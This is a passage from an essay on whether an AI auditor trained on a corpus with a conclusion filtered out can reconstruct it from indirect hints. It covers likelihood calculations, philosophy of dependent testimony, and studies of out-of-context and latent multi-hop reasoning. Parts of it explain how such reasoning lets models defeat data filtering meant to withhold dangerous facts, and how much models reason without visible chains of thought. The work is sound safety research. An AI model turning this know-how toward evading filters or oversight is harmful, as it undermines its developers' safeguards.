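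An auditor trained on such a literature could become far more confident in the conclusion than the original data justified. It would encounter hundreds of papers that rely on the claim, and might not notice that nearly all the support for it goes back to four papers from one laboratory. But the six critical papers would also be in its training data, as long as the filter kept their results. Greenberg found them by reading everything, and an auditor that did the same could be more sceptical than the experts. This is a good reason to want an auditor, though it depends on the auditor weighing the data rather than counting endorsements.

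### Findings that nobody cites any more

An engineer might try to find downstream texts by listing everything that cites the paper that established the conclusion, and then edit or delete those texts. This could work quite well for a recent finding.

Tracing a finding through citations works worst for the conclusions that people hold most firmly. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called the reason *obliteration by incorporation*. Once a finding becomes common knowledge, authors use it without citing its discoverer, and eventually most of them may not know who that was. Latour and Woolgar saw the same thing in the laboratory, where everything the scientists treated as self-evident had probably been disputed in earlier papers, and an outsider who asked about such things for too long seemed rude.

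*Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* examines uncited mentions of the work of Charles David Keeling, who measured the rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Authors often write "the Keeling curve" without giving a reference. The article found 1,150 records in Google Scholar that mention the curve by name, and notes that such informal mentions often far outnumber formal citations. A filter can still search for Keeling's name, but the link between smoking and lung cancer isn't named after its discoverer. A nurse who writes "Ask about smoking" on a lung patient's chart relies on that link without naming it or citing a source.

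The engineer could extend the search to papers that cite the citing papers, and so on. This catches more, but it soon takes in large parts of medicine that have little to do with smoking, and it still misses any author who learned the fact from a textbook and gave no reference. Citations therefore help most with findings new enough that authors still feel they need to cite a source. For older findings, the engineer has to search by meaning, which presuppositions and slang make difficult.

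### Traces in the design of later studies

Researchers also reveal what they accept by how they design their studies. A single paper that adjusts for smoking is weak evidence, but a pattern across many papers is stronger. If nearly everyone who studies radon, asbestos or diet as a cause of lung cancer adjusts for smoking, and hardly anyone adjusts for coffee, a reader can tell that they take smoking more seriously. If they also record how long ago each patient quit, they evidently expect the risk to change after people stop. That expectation points towards smoking being a cause and not just a correlate like yellow fingers, which are also associated with lung cancer but which no one would clean to lower the risk.

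The questions researchers stop asking can also reveal a withheld conclusion. They might first ask whether smoking causes lung cancer, and later ask only how tobacco smoke damages cells and causes tumours, or how quickly the risk falls after people stop smoking. A model that can tell roughly when each paper was written could detect this change. Researchers also drop questions because the answer was no or the funding ran out, but if the answer here had been no, they would have had little reason to study how smoke causes tumours.

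Greenberg's network contains a real example of this kind of trace for a doubtful claim. In 17 papers, researchers used animals or cells as models of the muscle disease, including mice altered to overproduce the protein from which β amyloid is made. Such a mouse is a useful model only if the protein matters in the human disease. To justify the models, the researchers cited primary data 32 times, and 31 of those citations went to the four supportive papers. Five of the model papers were among the ten most authoritative in the network, although none of them contained data on whether patients' muscles had the protein. Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals and found biased or invented support in eight. An auditor could therefore correctly infer from the mice and the grants that experts believed the claim, without learning anything about patients.

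The comparison group in a trial can also reveal a conclusion. When doctors test a new medicine, they often give the other patients an established treatment instead of a dummy pill, because they believe it works and think it would be wrong to leave patients without it. If the withheld conclusion is "drug A works", every trial that compares a newer drug with A hints at it. A smoking trial might offer one group a new drug to help them quit and the other standard counselling, then count the lung cancers in each group over the following decades. Nobody would plan that count without suspecting that quitting prevents lung cancer. An engineer can't remove this hint without deleting the trial, whose results are some of the best evidence the auditor could have.

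## Evidence for a conclusion and evidence that people accept it

A reader could learn what experts believed about the muscle disease from the mice and grant proposals in Greenberg's study, but could learn nothing about patients' muscles. Most of the smoking texts have the same limitation. A cigarette tax, a warning label and a joke about cancer sticks are all evidence that people accept the withheld conclusion, that smoking causes lung cancer. They are evidence for the conclusion itself only because people are more likely to accept a claim if it is true.

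How much people's acceptance of a conclusion supports it depends on the conclusion and on the people. If they accepted false claims as readily as true ones, their acceptance would be no reason to believe the conclusion.

### What a hundred hints add up to

The *odds* on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of finding that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false.

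Suppose the auditor's corpus contains 100 independent hints, each 1.05 times as likely if people accept C as if they don't. One hint barely changes the odds that people accept C, but all 100 together multiply those odds by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. An auditor that began at 50% would end up 99% sure that people accept C.

The hints do much less for C itself. Suppose people accept a claim of this kind 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Acceptance is then three times likelier when C is true, so an auditor that was certain of A should multiply its odds on C by 3. The hundred hints leave a little doubt about A, so they multiply the odds on C by slightly less:

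(0.9 × 131 + 0.1) / (0.3 × 131 + 0.7) ≈ 2.95

The top line covers the case in which C is true. There is a 0.9 chance that people accept C, which makes the hints 131 times likelier, and a 0.1 chance that they don't. The bottom line does the same for the case in which C is false. An auditor who starts at 50% should reach about 75%, and further hints can hardly change that estimate.

| Number of hints | Odds on A multiply by | Odds on C should multiply by | Odds on C if the auditor counts each hint separately |
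|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 131 | 2.95 | 18 |
| 1,000 | more than 10²¹ | 3.00 | about 4 × 10¹² |

The last column shows what happens when an auditor uses the correct factor for a single hint (1.03) but mistakenly treats each hint as separate evidence for C. After 100 hints, it would be 95% confident instead of 75%. An auditor that confused A with C would use the factor of 131 and reach 99%. Both overlook that once A is nearly certain, another cigarette tax adds almost no new evidence.

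It isn't obvious which of these a language model would resemble. Expected text changes a model less than surprising text does, so the thousandth mention of a cigarette tax should have a smaller effect than the first. But a model can predict what people write without distinguishing C from A.

The factor of 3 is made up. It could be far higher for a claim that many teams had tested separately, and it might be close to 1 for the claim about β amyloid, whose support came from four papers by one laboratory. The hints may also not be independent, since a dozen insurers can copy one price table. Such dependence would lower the 131 but would not change the ceiling of 3.

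With the same numbers, learning that people do *not* accept C should divide the odds on C by seven (0.7/0.1). An engineer who deleted every downstream text might therefore mislead the auditor in the other direction, because it could take their absence to mean that doctors had considered the idea and dropped it.

### What agreement is worth

The people who commission an audit already know A. They want to know how much more confident they should be in C if the auditor agrees with them.

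In a simple model, the auditor inherits an endorsement with probability λ, whatever the truth about C. Otherwise it judges the evidence for itself and gets the answer right with probability p. If C is true, the auditor endorses it with probability λ + (1 − λ)p. If C is false, it endorses it with probability λ + (1 − λ)(1 − p). The likelihood ratio of its agreement is therefore

(λ + (1 − λ)p) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − p))

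The table uses p = 0.8 and assumes that the commissioners were 90% confident before the audit.

| λ | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Commissioners' confidence after agreement | Chance that the auditor rejects C if C is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 97% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 93% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 91% | 8% |

A more capable auditor doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio can't exceed 1/λ however close p gets to 1. With λ = 0.25, agreement from a perfect judge of evidence has a ratio of 4, the same as agreement from a judge that is right 80% of the time and inherits nothing. Greater capability may even lower the ratio, because it may also raise λ. *Connecting the Dots* found that smaller models were less reliable at piecing together scattered hints. If a stronger model raised p from 0.8 to 0.95 but also raised λ from 0.25 to 0.5, the ratio would fall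 from 2.1 to 1.9.

Unlike agreement, disagreement is equally strong evidence at every λ below 1. The auditor rejects C with probability (1 − λ)p if C is false and (1 − λ)(1 − p) if C is true, and the ratio of these is p/(1 − p), or 4. A rejection would therefore lower the commissioners' confidence from 90% to 69% even if λ were 0.9. But at that λ the auditor would reject a false conclusion only 8% of the time, so the commissioners would learn almost nothing if it raised no objection.

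Disagreement keeps its full weight because, in the model, the auditor can inherit endorsements but not rejections. That assumption could easily be wrong for smoking. A filter that deletes "smoking causes lung cancer" might leave in a cigarette company's statement that "nobody has shown cigarettes to be harmful". If the auditor inherits an endorsement half the time and a rejection a tenth of the time, its disagreement has a weight of 2.3 instead of 4.

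The model also assumes that the auditor is equally good at recognising true and false conclusions. If the filter removed the hospital figures along with the claim, the auditor might recognise a true conclusion only half the time, because it would lack the evidence. If it still recognised a false one 80% of the time, it would be only 1.6 times as likely to disagree with a false conclusion as with a true one (0.8/0.5).

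Disagreement could also be worth more than 4, because the model's assumption that an auditor either copies or judges is probably wrong. A real auditor may weigh the hints together with the data. It would then reject C only if the data against C outweighed everything it had picked up about people's beliefs.

Experimenters would have to estimate λ by testing the auditor, since nobody can read it off a filtered corpus.

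### Followers who add nothing

An auditor with a high λ resembles a person who repeats someone else's opinion, and philosophers disagree about how much evidence such repeated opinions provide. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a layperson should side with whichever of two disagreeing experts has more colleagues who agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Intuitively, the agreement of a thousand such followers provides no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

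Goldman supports this with a calculation. Let X be the guru's belief in some hypothesis H, and Y a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio of the two beliefs together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first fraction measures the evidence that the guru's belief provides for H, and the second measures how much the follower's belief adds. A blind follower is certain to believe H if the guru does, whether or not H is true, so the second fraction is 1/1 and the follower's belief adds no evidence.

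Like a blind follower, someone who goes along with the guru 80% of the time, or 40%, adds no evidence if the percentage is the same when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls this person a *non-discriminating reflector*, who can add nothing even while being right as often as the guru. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group of dependent ones.

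If we replace the guru with people in general and the follower with the auditor, the second fraction is the likelihood ratio from the previous table. At λ = 1 the auditor is a blind follower. Under this substitution, p has to be the auditor's accuracy *on claims that people accept*. An auditor could be right about most medical questions and still have a low p when people are wrong, if the evidence that misled them would mislead it too.

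Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that judging a view by how many people hold it is often a bad idea. But he rejects Goldman's principle that dependent opinions add nothing, arguing that the calculation behind it depends on an illegitimate assumption. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, his objection is that Goldman overlooks how hearing from an expert's followers can change how much a listener should trust the expert. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know little about the weather but be good judges of meteorologists. If so, their belief is some evidence that this meteorologist is reliable.

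Jennifer Lackey also rejects the principle. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on disagreement, summarise her target as the assumption that several equally qualified opponents count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses her argument using the example of a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. Chad's answer seems to add something if he first checked Beth's working, or at least considered whether she was any good at logic. If he copied blindly, it adds nothing, but Lackey would say this is because he was irrational and so wasn't Beth's equal. She therefore sees no need for a general rule about dependence.

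Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts. The method is right 90% of the time and they never misapply it, so they all reach the same verdict, even if they have never met. Someone who hears that verdict from all of them should be 90% confident in it, the same as if they had heard it from one.

Barnett concludes that a second opinion adds nothing if the listener could have predicted it with certainty from the first. This rule also accommodates most of what Coady and Lackey argue for. Chad's decision to copy Beth's answer gives a listener new information unless the listener already knows that he trusts her.

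Someone who partly checks an answer before repeating it adds some evidence for it, but less than someone who reaches it independently. In Barnett's examples, each student is right five times out of six, so one answer justifies 83% confidence, and two independent answers that agree justify 96%. Suppose Chad copies Beth's answers but catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct one. Their agreement then justifies 91% confidence.

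Coady's reply is less useful for an AI auditor than for people who follow a meteorologist. Those people chose their forecaster and might have abandoned a bad one. An auditor may have absorbed an endorsement simply because it was common in the training data, and would probably have absorbed a popular mistake the same way. Even if it had learned to trust doctors more than astrologers, the people who commissioned it presumably did already. Lackey's reply is more useful for an auditor that works out what people believe and then checks the evidence anyway. That auditor resembles Chad looking for mistakes in Beth's working, and its agreement can be valuable evidence.

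The chickens are a problem even for an auditor with λ = 0, because its agreement is predictable if it uses the doctors' method. Differences in method can help. Barnett describes two students with complementary skills who rarely or never make the same mistakes. Their agreement is worth more than that of two independent students, and if they never share a mistake, it guarantees that their answer is correct. An auditor whose weaknesses differ from people's could therefore be more useful than one whose errors are independent of theirs.

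### Acceptance that the commissioners have already counted

Expert acceptance is real evidence, so an auditor that endorses C because doctors do is reasoning well. With the earlier numbers, acceptance triples the odds on C, and a person who had never heard what doctors think could learn something useful from an inherited verdict.

The commissioners are in a different position, because their confidence in C already includes what they know about the experts. Suppose they would have been 50% confident before considering anyone's opinion, and the experts' acceptance tripled the odds, raising this to 75%. If the auditor then reports a purely inherited verdict and the commissioners treat it as new evidence, they might triple the odds again and reach 90%, even though nobody has examined any patients in the meantime. Barnett quotes a rule that the philosopher Adam Elga regards as completely uncontroversial,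 that another opinion should move a person only to the extent that it is independent of the opinions they have already considered.

An audit could still find acceptance that the commissioners had missed. If they had considered only doctors, the auditor might show them that life insurers charge smokers more. Insurers lose money when they misjudge who will die early, so their acceptance is some evidence for the conclusion, provided they relied on their own records and didn't just ask the doctors. But this is a reason to look up insurance prices, which the commissioners can do without an auditor.

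### Downstream texts that are also tests

The ceiling of 3 is based on the assumption that every hint depends on C only through A. A cigarette tax fits that assumption, since legislators can only act on what they believe, but what happens after they pass the tax also depends on C directly.

Suppose smoking falls by half after a tax rise, and lung cancer rates begin to fall some 25 years later. The tax is evidence for A. The fall in cancer is evidence for C, even to someone who already knows A, because believing that smoking causes cancer wouldn't lower cancer rates if cigarettes were harmless. The evidence isn't conclusive, since cleaner air or less work with asbestos could also have reduced lung cancer. If the fall was 80% likely given C and 20% likely otherwise, it would multiply the odds on C by 4. Combined with the factor of 3 from acceptance, that multiplies the odds by 12, which would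 raise an auditor's probability for C from 50% to 92%.

A report on these cancer rates is a downstream text, because people probably wouldn't have raised the tax or written the report if they hadn't believed C. The report's existence is therefore evidence for A, while its figures are evidence for C. To separate the two, an engineer can ask whether the text would be any different if C were false but everyone still accepted it.

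| Text | In a world where everyone wrongly accepts C | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| A law requiring warning labels | The same | A |
| "We adjusted for smoking status" | The same | A |
| An insurer's higher prices for smokers | Perhaps the same at first, but competition would lower them unless smokers died sooner for some other reason | A, and a link between smoking and early death |
| Cancer rates after smoking declined | Probably no fall, unless something else caused one | A and C |
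| A trial that helped some smokers quit and then counted lung cancers | About as many cancers in both groups | A and C |

An auditor that endorses C because of the last two texts has derived it independently, even though both texts are downstream. λ covers only endorsements the auditor would have given whether or not C was true, so it excludes these.

Deleting every downstream text would therefore remove these tests too. An engineer could keep the yearly figures for smoking and lung cancer and delete the prose around them, but the pairing would still suggest that somebody suspected a connection, unless the engineer added similar tables for coffee, tea and other habits that nobody blames for lung cancer.

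## Inferring an unstated fact from many training documents

An ideal reasoner who read a hundred weak hints about cigarettes would be almost certain that people accept the withheld conclusion. A language model encounters such hints one at a time during training and isn't asked to combine them, but it may do so anyway through what researchers call *out-of-context reasoning*.

A model reasons out of context when it reasons from premises that appeared only in its training data to a conclusion, without the steps appearing in the prompt or its output. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and telling it to answer immediately. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts it learned separately: Swift was born in 1989, and Cela won the prize that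 year.

That is the *deductive* form, in which the answer follows from a few facts, and researchers call each fact in the chain a *hop*. In the *inductive* form, the model picks up something that many training texts reflect but none states. An auditor would need deduction if one web page showed tobacco smoke on an agency's list and another stated that everything on the list causes lung cancer. The auditor would need induction to learn what people believe about smoking from thousands of taxes, insurance prices and questionnaires.

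Evans assumes that a model deduces while computing its answer, but suggests that some inductive reasoning happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to predict the data. If so, an auditor could have reached a conclusion about smoking before anyone asks it.

### Hidden cities, coins and functions

*Connecting the Dots* tested the inductive form because of a safety concern. Even if developers delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data, a model might reconstruct it from hints such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

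Each experiment starts with a hidden value *z*, such as the identity of a city. One procedure, φ_T, generates training documents that depend on *z*, and another, φ_E, generates test questions that also depend on *z* but look different:

d₁, d₂, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z)  (training)

q₁, q₂, … ~ φ_E(z)  (testing)

The model sees the documents only during training and the questions only afterwards, so it must learn *z* to do well on the questions. In an audit, the training documents would be the downstream texts, and *z* would be whether people accept that smoking causes lung cancer.

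The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on five tasks and GPT-4 on four of them, leaving out Functions because of the cost.

| Task | Hidden value | A training document | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | The distance from City 50337 to Sydney is 16,900 km | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | The coin lands heads 70% of the time | The result of one flip | How likely is heads? |
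| Functions | f(x) is x/3, rounded down | f(19) = 6 | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of Functions | The two functions x − 1 and 3x, which have no names | 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, −19 gives −20 | Which functions might you have to compute? |
| Parity Learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | What is X2? |

For the city task, the researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random numbers. They compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, giving both the distance and the compass direction in five phrasings, which makes 5,000 items per hidden city. Another 45 items compared it with itself and the other hidden cities, bringing the total to 5,045. They excluded known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, since a model could otherwise guess its identity from its neighbours. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance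 so that it wouldn't match a figure the model had memorised.

The researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 in this way. When asked which city a number stood for, without being given any options, the models named the right one 56% of the time. They also beat models without this training at picking the right country, even when the other options were nearby countries. When choosing a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. The food question needs both forms of reasoning, because the model has to work out where the city is and then recall what people eat there.

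A model might answer "Paris" only because Paris is famous. To rule this out for open questions, the researchers shuffled the prompts and measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked about other hidden places. A model that answered "Paris" for every number would score no better on the real prompts than on the shuffled ones. In the Functions task, a model that guessed among the 19 function definitions would be right about 5% of the time.

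The researchers also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that they hadn't finetuned, and didn't let it write out any reasoning. It did worse than the finetuned models on all five tasks, and essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity problems. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference. This suggests that the finetuned models had learned the answer during training, rather than recalling some training documents at test time and working it out then. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since finetuning used thousands of documents and the researchers didn't try to optimise the prompts.

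Results on the other tasks varied. In the Functions task, the models could correctly define most of the simple functions, even x + 883. They did worse on functions that both multiply and add, and beat the baseline by only 6% when composing two learned functions. In the Mixture task, they predicted the training data almost perfectly but often failed to identify the two functions behind it, although they did better than chance.

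The coin experiment shows that someone who looks only at an auditor's answers can miss a leak. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% reliability. When the researchers asked the models which of the two coins they had been trained on, all of them preferred 80%, including those trained on the 70% coin. But the models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of this preference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A leak might likewise raise an auditor's probability for the withheld conclusion from, say, 60% to 70% without changing its answer.

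All five cities were famous because of another failure. When the researchers hid Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when they also provided distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model's existing bias toward well-known cities outweighed the evidence. The 56% therefore applies to answers that the model was already likely to give. This makes the smoking claim harder to withhold, since a model trained on what asbestos and soot do to lungs would probably need little more evidence to infer what tobacco smoke does.

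GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested. On three of them it was no better at predicting the training data, so it must have inferred more from the same data. Even so, *Connecting the Dots* judged that models of its time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that dangerous cases would require. Both models are now several generations old, and later researchers have mostly studied related abilities instead of repeating the city task, so it is hard to say how a current model would score on it.

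### Chaining facts without written steps

More recent evidence addresses the deductive form, which is hard to test partly because a model can get the right answer without any deduction. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" only because it has often seen that country mentioned near her name. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

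Such shortcuts spoil a test of reasoning, but the withheld conclusion would still leak to an auditor that used one. If "smoking" and "lung cancer" keep appearing in the same documents, the auditor can learn to connect them without deducing anything.

Other researchers avoid shortcuts by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports finetuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts. The models did well at combining two made-up facts when they could write out the steps, but failed when they couldn't. Without writing out the steps, they could still sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one learned in pretraining.

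Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small model from scratch on facts about abstract symbols, along with some two-hop questions. They then tested it on new two-hop questions, some of which used facts that the model had learned but that had never appeared in a two-hop question during training. The model could still answer if only the first fact was of this kind, but if the second was, it failed however long they trained it.

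Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's upper layers (the later stages of its computation), which had not learned to look up the second fact. The lower layers identified the link between the two facts, but training on the second fact alone had only taught the upper layers to output an answer that the lower layers had already found. When Zhang and colleagues made the model run the same layers twice, it succeeded on every kind of question.

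If large models work similarly, the agency's list is a serious leak. The fact that tobacco smoke is on the list might appear only once. But the model would get plenty of practice using the rule that everything on the list causes lung cancer, because the corpus would still state that asbestos and radon are on the list and that they cause lung cancer. The small model succeeded under these conditions. An engineer who carefully deletes only statements about smoking leaves all of those examples in place.

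Longer chains take much more training data to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models on made-up relationships, such as who instructs whom, and on questions that combined them. In their larger dataset, the models needed 20,000 training questions to learn two-hop questions, about 200,000 for three hops and 2 million for four. This increase came mainly from the number of possible combinations of relationships. When each of the first two hops could use only one relationship, 20,000 questions were enough even for four hops. Introducing the easier questions first also reduced the data needed, though the amount remained large.

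Large models show the same decline as chains of facts get longer. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, with written reasoning turned off. They used only chains for which the model could supply each fact separately.

| Where the facts were | Two hops | Three hops | Four or more hops |
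|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's memory | 37–64% correct | Lower than for two | At most 12% correct |
| In the prompt | 100% correct | At least 94% correct | From 81% for Kimi at four hops down to chance for the other two by six |

Smaller models may struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then introduced three more who each shared a birth year with someone in the first group. None of the models reliably did better than guessing when asked for the birth year of a person in the second group.

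In 2025, researcher Ryan Greenblatt published several posts that Evans describes as a notable update on past work. Greenblatt reported that the latest models at the time could combine two or three facts without writing out the steps, and could use meaningless filler text or a repeat of the problem to reason better.

Progress without written steps has nevertheless been slow. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures it with a *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. "CoT" stands for *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An earlier study of software tasks had found that horizons with written reasoning doubled every 182 days, and Redwood found that they grew about half as fast without it. Redwood attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written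 reasoning. Some of its questions tested factual recall, so the trend doesn't isolate reasoning. Greenblatt's earlier measurement for Redwood, on easy maths problems, has a different weakness, because he had no human timings and relied on Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate how long a typical contestant would take.

These limits would protect a conclusion that the auditor could reach only through a long chain of inferences, but they protect the smoking claim much less. It is one or two inferences away from each tax or questionnaire, and the hints don't depend on each other. A chain that needs four facts breaks if any one is missing. But if training fails to register nine out of ten hints about smoking, a corpus with 1,000 of them still leaves 100. With the numbers from the previous section, 100 hints are enough to make an auditor 99% sure that people accept the claim.

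Some experiments also suggest that models make simple deductions during training rather than when they answer. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, taught models relations such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c* and then asked whether *a* < *c*. The models mostly did better than chance but weren't consistent. The researchers' analysis suggests that the main reasoning happened in training, when the models learned to represent *a*, *b* and *c*. An auditor might likewise come to represent tobacco smoke as similar to asbestos, without having to deduce the claim.

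### Working back from an effect to its cause

*Abduction* is inferring the best explanation for an observation, such as why a government taxes cigarettes. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can do this when the possible explanations appear only in their training data.

They invented three chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of its replies. Then they showed each model a conversation in which it seemed to have behaved like one of the three, and asked for its name.

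After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Both models were better at describing the behaviour they had just seen than at naming the chatbot.

GPT-4o's one success needs qualifying, because the model called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before it had seen any replies. As with Paris and Ankara, the evidence worked when it favoured an answer the model already tended to give. Imran and colleagues suggest that the names may also have mattered, since Axolotl and Albatross have more tokens than Pangolin.

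In a second experiment, they trained models in seven rounds to use more and more words that begin with vowels. A GPT-4o model already trained on the description of Axolotl reached an average of 50% after four rounds, while one without that training needed all seven. Training on a description of the behaviour had made it easier to learn from examples. For a while the first model also called itself Axolotl more often, but this faded in later rounds, perhaps because the new training made it forget what it had learned earlier.

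If the same thing happens with smoking, an early text that only suggests the claim could make an auditor learn faster from later ones. After reading that "some people wonder about cigarettes", it might learn more from each later text about cigarette taxes or warning labels. Most filters would keep that sentence because it doesn't assert the claim. This is speculative, because Imran and colleagues tested only one behaviour in this way, and on a model from 2024.

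### From a narrow habit to a whole outlook

Training can also change a model's general outlook, including its views on subjects the training texts never mention. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names. The model then behaved in general as if it came from that century. Evans lists another experiment by Betley's group, in which a model trained to choose risky options in financial decisions described itself as "risk-loving", although the training data never mentioned risk.

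A list of old bird names contains no information about nineteenth-century medicine or politics. The model had presumably learned about these in pretraining, from texts of the period and later histories, and the bird names only made it more likely to answer from a nineteenth-century point of view. So this kind of training can lead a model to adopt an outlook it already knows enough about, but it probably can't teach the model a fact that is missing from its data.

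Terry tested whether favourite sports teams would have a similar effect on political opinions. He finetuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 examples in which it named a team from the American South as its favourite, and another on 98 examples in which it named a team from a coastal state. Before the experiment, he chose nine questions that asked the models to rate, for example, their support for gay marriage or gun rights from 0 to 9. He predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

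The prediction failed. Both models' answers changed considerably, but in similar ways and without a clear political direction. For instance, both became more supportive of the constitutional right to bear arms but also supported abortion. When asked to explain their more extreme answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense, such as "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

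Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model tended to deny having, or that the finetuning may have made them less coherent. Training a third copy on favourites with no regional or political associations, such as colours, would have helped to separate these explanations from an effect of sport. The experiment used fewer than 100 examples per model, so it can't rule out such generalisation, but it does show that people can't reliably predict which way a narrow habit will push a model's opinions.

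This could affect an audit even if the pretraining corpus is clean. In many of the sample conversations that developers use for finetuning, a cautious adviser might warn people about alcohol, sunburn or fatty food. None of these conversations would mention smoking. But an auditor trained on them might learn to disapprove of risky pleasures in general and endorse the smoking claim for that reason, rather than because of the evidence or what people believe about smoking. It might endorse a false claim that hot baths cause heart attacks for the same reason.

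### From five thousand distances to a real corpus

*Connecting the Dots* used 5,045 items for each hidden city, all similar in form and all about one value. Downstream texts are very different, but some of the differences make the unstated fact easier to infer and others make it harder, so they partly offset each other.

Each distance ruled out more than 95% of the Earth's surface. With the random error and the rounding, a reported distance could be off by up to about 280 km, so it placed the hidden city in a ring around the known one no more than 560 km wide. A ring of that width covers at most 560/12,742 of the Earth's surface, where 12,742 km is the Earth's diameter. One distance therefore favoured the true location over a place chosen at random by a factor of at least 22. Matching that would take more than 60 of the hints from the previous section, which each favoured the truth by a factor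 of 1.05. A person with a globe could find the approximate location of Paris from three or four distances. GPT-3.5 had about 2,500 and still named the right city only 56% of the time. But the researchers didn't try to find the smallest number that would work, so nobody knows how many distances the models needed.

The prompt also helped the model. Every training document came with an instruction explaining that a company had given numbers to real cities, so it was clear from the start that there was a city to identify. An ordinary corpus has nothing to indicate that cigarette taxes and insurance prices might be clues to the same fact.

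The auditor's task is easier in other ways. GPT-3.5 had to pick one city from thousands, while the question of whether smoking raises the risk of lung cancer has only a few possible answers. The question also names both smoking and lung cancer, so the auditor doesn't have to come up with the idea that they might be connected.

Downstream texts are spread thinly, but there can be many of them. Suppose a corpus of 550 billion tokens contains 100,000 sentences that rely on the smoking claim, each 20 tokens long. They make up only one part in 275,000 of the corpus, but there are about 20 times as many as there were items for Paris. *Connecting the Dots* points out that learning from pretraining data might be harder because so much of it is irrelevant, or easier because it is more diverse. A model trained on novels, tax law and medical forms that mention smoking has more ways to connect the claim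 to a question than one trained only on a table of distances.

The varied wording of downstream texts probably matters less than it seems. Every document about City 50337 used that same name, whereas these texts mention "smoking", "forty a day" and "cancer sticks". The Mixture task suggests that models learn less well when the hidden value has no name. But a model learns in pretraining that these expressions all refer to cigarettes, and most of the texts would probably use an ordinary word for cigarettes anyway.

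A bigger difference is that some texts deny the withheld conclusion. The errors in the distances were random, so they tended to cancel. An average of 500 such errors would typically be only about 5 km from zero. Denials from cigarette companies all err in the same direction, so they don't cancel, however many a model reads. Models can sometimes discount such sources. Evans describes research in which a model was more likely to absorb an assertion from a source that had proved reliable. Filtering makes this harder because it removes the explicit statements that contradict the companies. An auditor could therefore trust the companies more than a model trained on the full corpus would.

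A large modern auditor would probably learn that people accept the smoking claim, since the claim is simple, resembles others in the corpus, and has left traces in many kinds of text. A conclusion that only a few specialists rely on might well stay hidden. Neither judgement rests on a direct test, because none of these experiments used downstream texts. In synthetic document finetuning, which comes closer to this case, researchers train a model further on machine-written texts that assume a claim.

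### Inferences the auditor makes in writing

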